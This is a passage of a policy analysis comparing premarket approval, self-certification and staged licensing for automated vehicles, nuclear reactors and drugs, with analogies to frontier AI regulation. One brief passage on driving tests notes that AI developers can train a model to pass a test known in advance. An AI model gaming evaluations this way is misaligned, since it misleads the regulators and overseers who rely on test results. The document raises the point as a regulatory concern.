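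Whether a manufacturer can certify an automated car depends on the car's physical design. *DOT releases new policy providing guidance for automated vehicle regulations* (Brown, 2016) quotes NHTSA's conclusion that there was "no specific legal barrier" to selling a highly automated vehicle of conventional design that met the existing standards. Suppose a company installs the same driving software in two cars, one with a steering wheel and pedals and one without. It can certify the first even if the software drives badly, because the certificate does not cover driving, but it would have difficulty certifying the second, however well the software drives, because that car has no brake pedal.

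NHTSA can treat bad software as a safety defect, and some states require permits for driverless cars. But no federal official has to approve a car's automated driving before the car goes on sale, and the manufacturer has no federal driving standard to certify against.

### Premarket approval considered in 2016

NHTSA discussed this gap in its 2016 policy and asked whether Congress should let it approve automated vehicles before sale. It said it was neither endorsing nor opposing the idea. Under the full version, companies could not make or sell an automated vehicle until NHTSA had assessed and approved it. The approval would have covered the vehicle's whole performance, including aspects that no standard addressed.

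Its case for approval was that a federal judgement that these vehicles were safe might help the public accept them and so bring them into use sooner. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already approved complex, software-driven products such as aircraft autopilots before use.

NHTSA also saw serious difficulties in replacing self-certification, which would need new legislation and a large increase in resources. There were no agreed measures or tests of automated driving, so the agency would at first have had to rely on engineering judgement, and companies would have struggled to predict its decisions. The FAA warned that aviation was a poor comparison because the FAA dealt with few manufacturers and rarely had to approve an entirely new airliner. Carmakers bring out new models every year, and a slow review could hold up production. Frontier AI is closer to aviation than to carmaking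 in its number of firms, but its models change far more often than airliners do.

The lack of tests is a less decisive objection to premarket approval than it seems, because self-certification depends on tests even more. A manufacturer cannot certify compliance with a standard that does not exist, whereas an official can still exercise judgement without one. The FDA judges new drugs without a published standard for each, but it has decades of experience with clinical trials. NHTSA had no comparable experience with driving software.

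NHTSA therefore also considered a hybrid in which manufacturers would go on certifying whatever the standards covered, and the agency, or an outside expert under its supervision, would approve new features the standards did not cover. As NHTSA wrote standards for those features, manufacturers would begin certifying them themselves. Another version would have reserved approval for the systems most critical to safety. The Department of Transportation's hazardous-materials agency already used a similar approach. It let companies certify most shipments themselves but required an independent examination and then its own approval for explosives.

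If the dummy pedestrians in a driving test always appear at the same places and times, a manufacturer can program the car to brake there without detecting anybody. NHTSA wanted to vary the test to prevent this, but the law requires standards to be stated in "objective" terms, which NHTSA had read since the 1970s to mean that repeating a test under identical conditions must give identical results. NHTSA believed it could vary the conditions anyway, and suggested that Congress confirm this. AI developers can similarly train a model to pass a test they know in advance.

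According to IT Law Wiki's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, the department soon replaced the policy, issuing *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* in September 2017, and Congress never granted the approval power.

### Exemptions under Part 555

A company whose car cannot meet a standard may ask for an exemption under Part 555 of NHTSA's regulations. It must show that compliance would cause it substantial economic hardship, that the exemption would help develop a new safety feature or a low-emission vehicle, or that the car is at least as safe overall as one that complies. The agency must also find that the exemption is in the public interest. An exemption not based on hardship lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any twelve months.

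Here, as with a drug, the default is that the company may not sell the car until NHTSA gives permission. Zoox at first avoided the process by certifying that its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met the standards. NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether it did. Zoox insisted that it had certified the cars in good faith on a reasonable reading of the standards, but acknowledged NHTSA's position that the standards required certain human controls.

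A new federal policy helped to end the dispute. Under an automated-vehicle framework announced in April 2025, NHTSA extended a simpler exemption programme to American-built vehicles. The programme had previously covered only foreign ones. That August, NHTSA exempted Zoox's demonstration fleet and closed the inquiry. EVMagz reports that the agency also made Zoox remove its claims that the cars met all the standards.

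To charge passengers, Zoox still needed a Part 555 exemption. It applied on 22 August 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Cars Get Special Pass from Safety Rules*, and NHTSA granted the exemption on 30 July 2026. The eleven-month wait was close to the FDA's target for reviewing a standard new drug application. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors and crash protection. NHTSA (2026) granted it on the basis that the car is at least as safe overall as a compliant car.

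That finding did not amount to a driving test. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes NHTSA acknowledging that no performance requirements exist for a system that replaces the driver, and that it could not demand better performance when deciding on an exemption. The agency could check whether the robotaxi stopped in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal, but its decision did not depend on how reliably the software would notice a cyclist.

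NHTSA attached conditions, however, including some on how the cars operate. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Donelson, lists several. Trained staff must be available to assist remotely at all times. The cars may not run in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. Zoox must report crashes, software milestones and monthly figures on events such as traffic citations, and must be able to halt the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger. The agency can widen, suspend or revoke the permission as it learns more, so the arrangement looks rather like a licence.

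A company that certifies its car as compliant avoids these conditions and any limit on the number of vehicles, so it has good reason to try certification first. Tesla did so with the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA immediately opened an audit of about 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the agency will examine the data supporting the certification and how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards did not apply to the car.

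Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* reports that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, sees no reasonable reading of the standards under which the Cybercab complies. NHTSA's actions support his view. The agency treated the missing controls as a problem for Zoox, and it was still rewriting several of the relevant standards when the Cybercab went into service. But opening an audit does not stop Tesla from carrying passengers. Unless the company gives way, it can continue the service while NHTSA tries to establish, perhaps in court, that the cars violate particular standards.

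Changes to the federal standards may soon make such disputes unnecessary. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes proposals to update the standards on brakes, wipers and gear shifting, with mirrors, lamps and others to follow. The agency expects that companies may no longer need individual exemptions once it finishes. It is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first standards on automated driving performance. If the old standards are updated before the new ones are in place, companies will be able to certify cars without manual controls, free of conditions like Zoox's, while no federal standard covers how well the cars drive.

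### Bills that would require a safety case

Members of Congress have proposed to fill the gap with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 7390*, 2026). According to a summary in PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, companies would have to prepare a safety case for each version of an automated driving system before selling or importing it. The case would cover the system's hardware and software, the conditions in which it could operate, its hazards, its driving skills and its cybersecurity.

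Smart Cities Dive, citing a lawyer's analysis, reports that manufacturers could certify their own safety cases under the draft bill a House subcommittee considered in January. This would be looser than self-certification for crash protection. NHTSA can prove a crash certificate false by measuring 720 in a test where the limit is 700. To challenge a safety case, it would have to show that the company overlooked a hazard or drew conclusions its tests didn't support, and the company would know far more about the system than NHTSA. A safety case would still force the company to set out its reasoning before sale, and investigators could check that reasoning after a crash.

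The bill is contentious partly because it would override state rules. In his testimony on the draft, Brooks (2026) objected to what he considered a broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority. The subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*).

A separate House transport bill, the Build America 250 Act, would require safety cases for automated trucks and buses. According to Baker Donelson, the manufacturer would have to show under the draft that the vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable human-driven one. Neither bill had become law by September 2026.

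## Staged licensing of nuclear reactors

A company that wants a commercial power reactor needs the NRC's permission before it builds one, and normally a second permission before it loads the fuel. Two features define staged licensing: the company needs permission before the dangerous thing exists, and passing one stage does not guarantee passing the next. If the NRC doesn't respond at either stage, the company has to wait, as a drug company does. Carmakers, by contrast, normally need no federal safety approval before they sell a new model.

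A reactor without fuel is no more dangerous than any other large building site, so the NRC can let construction start while it still has doubts about operation. A frontier AI model has no comparable harmless period during development, because its developer runs it throughout training.

### Two permissions under Part 50

Part 50 of the NRC's regulations contains the older licensing route. The applicant first submits a preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the site, the main design criteria and how the plant would respond to accidents. NRC engineers review the report and question the company about it, while other staff assess the environmental effects. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of experts, also reviews the application and reports on it.

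Under the NRC's *§ 50.58 Hearings and report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the agency must hold a hearing on every construction permit for a commercial reactor, even if nobody objects. Administrative judges usually hear any dispute, and if there is none, the commissioners question their own staff about the review.

The company doesn't have to finish the design first. According to section 50.35 on FindLaw, the application must describe the proposed design and identify the main features that protect the public. The company can leave other technical details for the final safety report if that is reasonable. If a safety feature still needs research, the company must have a programme reasonably designed to settle the open questions. The NRC must also have reasonable assurance that the company will settle them by the latest planned completion date, and that the plant can operate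 at the proposed site without undue risk.

Suppose a company plans to use a new emergency cooling valve that nobody has tested at full temperature. It can get a construction permit and start building while it tests the valve. But the permit doesn't approve the valve unless the company specifically requested and received that approval. If the valve fails its tests in the fourth year of construction, the company must redesign it and may have to tear out finished work.

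To get an operating licence, the company files a final safety analysis report on the completed design. The advisory committee reviews the project again, but the NRC may skip the hearing if no affected person requests one. eCFR's *§ 50.57 Issuance of operating license* requires the agency to find that the company has substantially completed the plant in line with its permit and that there is reasonable assurance that operation won't endanger the public. The agency must also find the company technically qualified and, unless it is an electric utility, financially qualified. While a hearing is pending, the company can ask to run tests at up to 1 per cent of full power, or to operate above that level but below full power.

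### Why a permit can leave safety questions open

The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961). The company wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie about 35 miles from Detroit. In August 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued a provisional construction permit, even though its own advisory committee had been at best noncommittal about the reactor's safety. The law did not then require a public hearing, and the Commission held none before issuing the permit. Three labour unions challenged the permit.

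All sides agreed that the Commission had to find "adequate protection" of public health and safety before it licensed operation. The unions argued that it had to be equally sure before it allowed construction. The Commission admitted that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant radioactive material. It had found only reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could operate safely at the site.

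The US Supreme Court ruled for the company. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, reasoned that reactor technology was changing fast and that engineers might solve some of its problems during construction. The company was building at its own risk and might lose everything it spent. When it applied to operate the reactor, the Commission would have no authority to consider that investment. Even after the Commission granted a licence, the company would have to raise the power in stages, with a public hearing at each stage.

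Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, did not believe that officials could ignore a finished plant. He wrote that once a company had invested millions, momentum would favour the applicant over the public, and that no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. The majority had answered a question about legal authority, but Douglas was predicting how officials would behave, and a rule against considering the investment does not prove that they would ignore it.

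The company received its operating licence, and the reactor, Fermi 1, started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. The plant contained nearly all the radioactivity, and the reactor later ran again before closing permanently in 1972. The accident shows that the worries about the design were reasonable, though it doesn't prove that the Commission gave in to momentum.

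### Shoreham, finished but never in commercial service

The Long Island Lighting Company received a construction permit for its Shoreham plant, on the north shore of Long Island, in 1973. During construction, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led the NRC to require much more detailed emergency plans before it would license a plant to run at full power. Such plans usually depend on local police, buses and roads. In February 1983 Suffolk County concluded that it could not evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in a plan. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the county.

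The company wrote an evacuation plan that relied on its own employees. In 1985 the NRC let it test the reactor at up to 5 per cent of full power. In 1987 the agency changed its rules to make it easier to approve a utility's plan when local governments would not cooperate, and in April 1989 it granted a full-power licence. By then the company had agreed with the state to close the plant and transfer it to a public authority for one dollar, in return for recovering much of its loss through higher electricity rates. The plant had cost about $5.5 billion, while early estimates were less than $100 million.

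Shoreham supports part of Douglas's prediction, since the NRC changed its rules and then licensed the finished plant over the objections of the county and the state. But the investment did not get the plant into service. The main obstacle was a requirement that the NRC had tightened after construction began, and meeting it depended on governments the NRC couldn't command. A utility could therefore build what its permit allowed and end up with a plant it couldn't use.

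### Settling more questions before construction

The NRC published a second licensing route, Part 52, in the same month that it licensed Shoreham. The rule, *Early Site Permits; Standard Design Certifications; and Combined Licenses* (1989), let companies settle most licensing questions before they spent heavily on construction.

An early site permit settles whether a site is suitable, and a company can get one before it has chosen a reactor. The application includes a safety analysis of the site based on the number, type and thermal power of the reactors that might go there, according to eCFR's *§ 52.17 Contents of applications; technical information*. Design certification lets a designer get a standard reactor design approved without naming a site. The NRC invites public comment and then certifies the design by issuing a regulation. The rule on eCFR requires the designer to supply enough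 detail for the NRC to write the inspection requirements and for a future builder to write its construction specifications.

A utility can then apply for a combined licence, which authorizes construction and, subject to conditions, operation. The application can refer to an early site permit and a certified design, and opponents generally can't reopen questions that the NRC settled when it approved them. Before issuing the licence, the NRC holds a public hearing and, under *42 USC 2235* (OpenJurist), must have reasonable assurance that the utility will build and run the plant as the licence and the law require.

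Since the NRC makes this decision before the plant exists, the licence has to set out the inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) that will show whether the company built what was approved. For example, if the design relies on a pump that delivers at least 400 litres of water a second, the licence might require the company to run the installed pump and measure its flow. If the pump reaches only 380, the company must fix it or get the licence changed. The company does the tests and reports the results, and NRC inspectors check a sample of the work. The agency must find that the plant meets every criterion before the company may load fuel.

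Opponents can still ask for a hearing at the end, but only on narrow grounds. According to an NRC document on the 1989 rule, they must make a prima facie showing (evidence that would be enough if nobody rebutted it) that the plant fails one or more of the criteria. Someone who thinks 400 litres a second was never enough has to file a separate petition asking the NRC to change the licence.

Part 52 therefore gives investors more certainty, but it requires a nearly complete design before construction starts. Brennan argued for leaving questions open because engineers might answer them while building, and that argument is much weaker under Part 52.

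### Vogtle 3 and 4

Southern Nuclear, which operates the Vogtle plant in Georgia, used all these parts of the system to add two reactors there. It applied for an early site permit in August 2006 and for combined licences in March 2008. In August 2009 the NRC granted the site permit and a limited work authorization, which allowed some early construction. Under the NRC's draft rules, applicants do such work entirely at their own risk, and it has no bearing on whether the agency later issues the main licence.

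Southern had chosen Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor. The NRC had certified the design in 2006, but Westinghouse then revised it, so the NRC had to certify the new version before it could license the plant. The commissioners voted four to one to approve the licences. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because he wanted a binding commitment to make the safety changes that followed the 2011 accident at Fukushima.

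| Step | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Early site permit | August 2009 | August 2009 |
| Certification of the revised AP1000 | December 2011 | December 2011 |
| Combined licence | February 2012 | February 2012 |
| NRC finding that the plant met the acceptance criteria | August 2022 | July 2023 |
| Start of fuel loading | October 2022 | August 2023 |
| First self-sustaining chain reaction | March 2023 | February 2024 |
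| Commercial operation | July 2023 | April 2024 |

The owners originally expected the reactors to start in 2016 and 2017. Most of the delay arose during construction. Southern began loading fuel within about ten weeks of the NRC's finding for Unit 3 and about three weeks for Unit 4, and no opponent forced a Shoreham-style dispute over the finished plant. But the licence specified the plant in such detail that Southern repeatedly had to request changes while building it. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC now suggests that some of those changes may not have been important to safety.

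A combined licence doesn't oblige its holder to build. The NRC issued combined licences for more than a dozen reactors, but only the two at Vogtle have entered service. The owners of a South Carolina plant abandoned two half-built AP1000 reactors in 2017. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) cites a count by the American Action Forum, a think tank, of only two nuclear plants approved under the 1989 framework, which is closer to the number of reactors completed than to the number licensed.

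### A licence, a certified design and an approved product

The NRC's certification of the AP1000 approved the design but did not entitle Westinghouse to build one anywhere. Southern's licences covered two particular reactors on one site, and the NRC had judged the company's qualifications to run them. Another utility that wanted an identical pair would need its own licences, though it could rely on the certified design. The people who operate a reactor's controls also need individual licences.

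The NRC licenses every commercial power reactor, whereas the FDA's approval of a drug allows the manufacturer to sell any number of tablets to any number of patients, so long as each tablet matches the approved specifications. Calls to "license" frontier AI can refer to any of these arrangements. A government could license a developer to train and run models at a particular data centre, much as the NRC licensed Southern at Vogtle. But a licence for the developer alone would not cover what other people do with a model after the developer publishes its weights.

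### The push for faster decisions

Congress and the White House have tried to speed up the NRC. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 reduced fees for advanced-reactor applicants and created prizes for companies that reach certain licensing milestones. It also required the NRC to decide some combined-licence applications within 25 months, provided that the reactor would use an approved design and stand at or next to an existing nuclear site.

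Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, went further by directing the NRC to set deadlines of 18 months for final decisions on new reactors and 12 months for decisions on keeping existing ones running. Limits on the fees the agency can recover are meant to enforce these deadlines. The NRC may therefore lose money if it misses a deadline, but the reactor still needs its approval.

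The order also required a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules. According to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*, the agency had nine months to propose the changes and 18 months to finalize them, so the deadlines fell in February and November 2026. The NRC did not issue its main reactor-licensing proposal until 1 July. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told Power Magazine that he expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

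That proposal is 553 pages long and combines 17 sets of changes, including revisions to Parts 50 and 52. The NRC would have fewer grounds for ordering changes to a certified design after construction starts, and a company could more easily make some changes itself. Both revisions would reduce the builder's risk, but the first would also make it harder for the NRC to act on information it learns after construction starts.

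The NRC had already finished Part 53, a new route that Congress ordered in 2019. The commissioners affirmed it on 25 March 2026, and companies may use it instead of the older routes, Parts 50 and 52. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, writes that Part 53 relies much more on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely various chains of failures are and how much harm they would do. Parts 50 and 52 were developed around reactors cooled by ordinary water, and many of their detailed requirements don't fit other designs. Under Part 53, an applicant proposes its own risk measures and shows how the design meets them.

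Part 53 changes the evidence applicants must provide more than it changes the licensing stages. The findings required for a construction permit under *10 C.F.R. § 53.1333* are almost word for word those in Part 50, including the allowance for unfinished safety research. A company that takes this route still needs a separate operating licence after construction, under *§ 53.1387 Issuance of operating licenses*. Part 53 also offers a combined licence, whose holder must notify the NRC at least 270 days before loading fuel.

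### Hearings and outside review

The NRC has also set time limits for contested hearings. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) describes schedules of 18, 12 and six months, depending on how complex the application is. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that most construction permits and operating licences will be on the 18-month schedule, and that the rule covers proceedings announced on or after 3 December 2026. The rule does not cover disputes over first operation under a combined licence.

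Judges used to wait for the NRC's staff to finish their technical review before holding a hearing. A hearing will now start soon after the judges accept an objection for argument, and the NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, expects it to end no later than the staff review. This should save time, but opponents may have to prepare their case before seeing the staff's full analysis, which is often the best source of evidence about a design's weaknesses.

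*House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) reports that the House voted in November to end compulsory hearings on certain uncontested applications, where no affected party requests a hearing. The Senate had not yet acted on the bill. If the bill becomes law, the commissioners will no longer have to question their staff in a formal hearing on these applications when no opponent has the money or interest to intervene.

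An NRC rule published on 17 November 2026 also limits the advisory committee to the reviews that the agency considers compulsory under the statute, with a focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments. The committee would still review applications for new reactors, but the NRC would no longer have to send it applications to extend existing licences.

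Environmental reviews have become shorter for similar projects. In May 2026, the NRC adopted general findings for 100 of the 119 environmental issues it examines for new reactors, according to National Law Review's *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026). An applicant can rely on these findings if its reactor and site fit the assumptions behind them and no significant new information has emerged.

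### The construction permits of 2026

The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced power reactors between March and November 2026. The first went to TerraPower for a sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. Associated Press' *US issues first commercial construction permit for a nuclear reactor in years* (2026) puts the reactor's cost at up to $4 billion. The NRC finished its technical review in less than 18 months, nine months faster than it had estimated, according to Power Magazine's *A Historic First*. The commissioners stressed that the permit "does not constitute approval of the design". TerraPower still has to file its final safety report and obtain an operating licence.

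In September the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, received a construction permit for a small reactor at Clinch River after a review that the NRC (2026) said took 14 months. TVA combined this permit, issued under Part 50, with an early site permit it had held under Part 52 since 2019. It had not announced when construction would start, according to T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor*.

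The third permit, issued in November, covers four gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott, Texas, which will mainly supply steam to a Dow chemical plant. Kovaleski quotes Nieh in *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor* as saying that the agency met its 18-month schedule.

All three projects use the older two-step approach. It suits a company building the first reactor of its kind, because the company may not be able to supply the detail that a combined licence requires. The quick reviews show that the NRC can decide on a construction permit in well under two years, but not yet that it can license the finished reactors quickly, because the hardest evidence about how the reactors will perform comes at the next stage.

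### Reactors authorized by the Department of Energy

The Department of Energy can authorize reactors in its own research programmes without an NRC licence. On the same day as the NRC order, Trump signed Executive Order 14301, which set a goal of bringing at least three advanced reactors to criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by 4 July 2026. The department chose its first 11 projects in August 2025, according to Rigzone's *4 US Advanced Nuclear Reactors Successfully Demonstrated, DOE Says*.

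Four reactors reached criticality in time: Antares Nuclear's on 4 June, Valar Atomics' on 18 June, Deployable Energy's on 30 June and Aalo Atomics' on 4 July (Power Magazine, *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*, 2026). Aalo went from breaking ground to criticality in about eight months. But most of the four reactors reached criticality in zero-power tests, which produce almost no heat. These tests confirm that the chain reaction behaves as predicted, but reveal much less about whether the cooling and controls would work at full power.

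The department also approves reactors in stages. Power Magazine's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026) reports that the department gave Valar's safety analysis preliminary approval in February 2026 and final approval in April, before a review of the company's readiness to operate. The department made these decisions while it was trying to meet the July goal. The NRC has no duty to make its licensees succeed, although it too now works under presidential deadlines.

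These companies still need the NRC's approval before they can sell commercial reactors, but a rule the agency issued in October 2026 makes it easier for them to reuse their test data. Applicants must identify the differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Critics including the Union of Concerned Scientists feared the rule could weaken independent civilian oversight, partly because some of the data might be classified. The NRC replied that it would still conduct its own review and that its safety requirements had not changed.

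The thoroughness of that review will depend on the people who carry it out. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff losses at the agency and a White House proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its most experienced people and that interns and fellows would replace them.

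## Why drugs, cars and reactors came under different regimes

Congress chose the three regimes between 1938 and 1966, in response to different problems. The reasons for each choice have to come from what legislators knew at the time and what they already had to work with, because nobody in Congress compared drugs, cars and reactors to decide which regime suited each.

### A poisonous solvent and a sedative

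In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, and added raspberry flavouring. According to EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*, the law required no safety test, so the company checked only the colour, taste and smell before shipping 633 lots. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the deaths at 71 adults and 34 children.

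Almost all the FDA's inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining stock, and with local officials they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. The recall came too late for the more than a hundred people killed by the other six gallons. The legal basis for seizing the drug was also weak. The FDA could treat it as mislabelled because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the company would probably have broken no federal law.

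Animal studies had already shown that diethylene glycol, the solvent in Elixir Sulfanilamide, was poisonous. Banning it would have prevented these deaths, but not deaths from the next untested ingredient. The larger gap in the law was that sellers didn't have to find out whether a new medicine was toxic. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, reported on the deaths to Congress in *Elixir Sulfanilamide* (1938). He asked for new drugs to be licensed, so that they would stay out of general distribution until tests had shown them to be safe. Congress required the tests, but let a drug go on sale if officials didn't object in time.

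The thalidomide case later showed what a reviewer could do under that law. A German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom had missing or malformed limbs. The American application reached Frances Kelsey at the FDA in September 1960, more than a year before doctors publicly linked the drug to birth defects. She objected to the quality of the data, then raised reports that the drug damaged patients' nerves. She also asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy, which the applicant could not supply.

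When the FDA reviewed thalidomide in 1960, the company applying to sell it had to satisfy the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, that it was safe. Her doubts about nerve damage were therefore enough to keep the drug off the US market before anyone knew that it caused birth defects. A regulator who had to prove the danger would have had no case on birth defects until late 1961.

The thalidomide episode is weaker evidence for the stricter premarket review that Congress created in 1962, because the 1938 law had been enough to prevent sales. But that law worked only because one reviewer kept raising objections before each deadline, and it did not stop the company from distributing the drug to doctors for trials. Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA, that officials had already developed much of modern drug review during the 1950s, including judgements about whether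 drugs worked. If he is right, Congress partly wrote existing practice into law.

### Known crash forces and unused designs

By 1966, cars were killing close to 50,000 Americans a year, mostly one or two at a time. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) recounts that earlier safety efforts concentrated on roads and drivers. The industry encouraged this focus. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) reports that manufacturers argued that bad driving caused accidents, so they only had to make cars safe in normal use. The public and the courts accepted this argument.

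Some doctors and engineers assumed instead that crashes would continue, and asked what injured people during them. Much of the harm comes from the "second collision", when the occupant hits the steering column, dashboard or windscreen. A person who stops from speed *v* over a distance *d* undergoes an average deceleration of *v*²/2*d*. From 50 kilometres an hour, this is about 197 times the acceleration of gravity if the person stops within 5 centimetres, and about 20 times if they stop over 50 centimetres. A belt that stretches slightly or a steering column that collapses gives the body more distance in which to stop.

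A Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff held 11 hearings on car safety between March 1965 and March 1966 and questioned 46 witnesses, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). By then Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory had built an exhibition car with more than 60 safety features, and the government already required certain safety devices on the cars it bought. Manufacturers had used few of these ideas in ordinary cars. Ford's Lee Iacocca said, "Styling sells cars and safety does not," according to Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*.

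The problem Congress faced was therefore mostly that existing knowledge was not being used, and written standards were a natural remedy. The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* required officials to issue the first standards by 31 January 1967, less than five months after the President signed it, and to base them on "existing safety standards". Bunch and Kubacki found that one of the first standards, on steering columns, rested entirely on the industry's own research.

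Congress wanted later standards to go further. As Mashaw and Harfst explain in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, the new agency was supposed to make manufacturers develop safety technology that they would not have pursued on their own. Its power to oversee recalls was almost an afterthought. Reformers of the period thought older agencies were slow because they decided one case at a time, and they wanted general rules instead. Approving each car individually would have brought back the method they disliked.

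### Reactors before private industry

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear energy a government monopoly, kept most of the technology secret and barred private companies from owning reactors or their fuel. The 1954 Act let companies build and run reactors under licence, although the government kept ownership of the fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964. A reactor licence was a limited exception to a ban, whereas carmakers were already free to sell cars when Congress imposed duties on them in 1966.

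American officials expected that a reactor accident could be very serious even before any American company had run a commercial power reactor or any nuclear power plant had suffered a major accident. Some of the fuel in a Canadian research reactor had melted in 1952. In 1950 a safety committee of the Atomic Energy Commission had already proposed that nobody should live within 0.01 × √*P* miles of a reactor, where *P* was its heat output in kilowatts. A 1,000-kilowatt research reactor needed about a third of a mile, while a large modern plant, which produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, would need 17 miles. Companies later built much closer to towns by enclosing reactors in containment buildings, and the regulator had to judge whether each building was good enough.

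Congress also had a model for the two-step licence in the Communications Act of 1934, which required a radio station to get one permission to build its transmitter and another to broadcast.

The worst accident at an American commercial reactor came 25 years after the United States chose to license reactors. In March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Little radioactive material escaped.

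Safety reviews had concentrated on dramatic failures such as a large pipe suddenly breaking, but the Three Mile Island accident began with a small fault that operators made worse. The NRC issued no new operating licences for the rest of 1979, and then demanded better training, clearer control rooms and more detailed emergency plans. It kept the construction permit and the operating licence. Because reactors already needed approval at both stages, reformers argued about what the NRC should examine before granting it. The alternative licensing route under Part 52 came a decade later, and was more a response to the cost and uncertainty of licensing than to the accident.

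Congress required licenses for nuclear power plants before any had suffered a major accident. It required premarket review of drugs after one disaster and strengthened that requirement after another. A disaster may explain when Congress acts, but it doesn't explain which regime Congress chooses.

### How well people understood the danger

One explanation that fits all three cases is how far knowledge about one product carries over to another. A given blow to the head does the same damage in any car, so one limit on head injury can cover every model. Knowing that one drug is safe is much less help in judging the next. Reactors in 1954 were like drugs in this respect, because companies and government laboratories were considering several quite different designs and had little experience with any of them.

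How much people knew about the dangers does not, by itself, explain the three regimes as well. The solvent in Elixir Sulfanilamide was already known to be poisonous, and regulators understood car crashes less well than the 1966 Act implied. When NHTSA tried to require airbags or other automatic protection, it had to admit that it had not specified its test dummies well enough, and that differences between dummies could affect a car's result. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit blocked much of the rule because of these flaws. The dangers of water-cooled reactors became far better understood over the following decades, yet there was no move to self-certification. Ignorance may have led Congress to choose licensing for reactors, but it can't be the main reason that licensing lasted.

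Approval also requires considerable knowledge. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug reviewers usually know where to look for harm, such as in the liver, and have established ways to measure it. A reviewer who did not know what to test for could approve or refuse every product, but could hardly tell good ones from bad.

### How many products there are and how often they change

An agency can examine a few reactors individually, but it would struggle to do so with thousands of products that change every year. This explains why reactors and cars came under different regimes, but not why drugs and cars did, because more than 3,000 drug products went through the FDA's procedure between 1938 and 1962, while a handful of companies made nearly all American cars. Time reported that Ford's 1966 plan for the car industry to police itself needed only four company presidents and an outside chairman.

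The timing of model changes is a better argument than their number for letting carmakers self-certify. Carmakers traditionally changed models in late summer, and NHTSA moved one airbag deadline from July to August 1973 to match. A late approval could have disrupted a whole year's production, whereas a drug company can start selling as soon as its drug is approved.

### How much damage one failure can do

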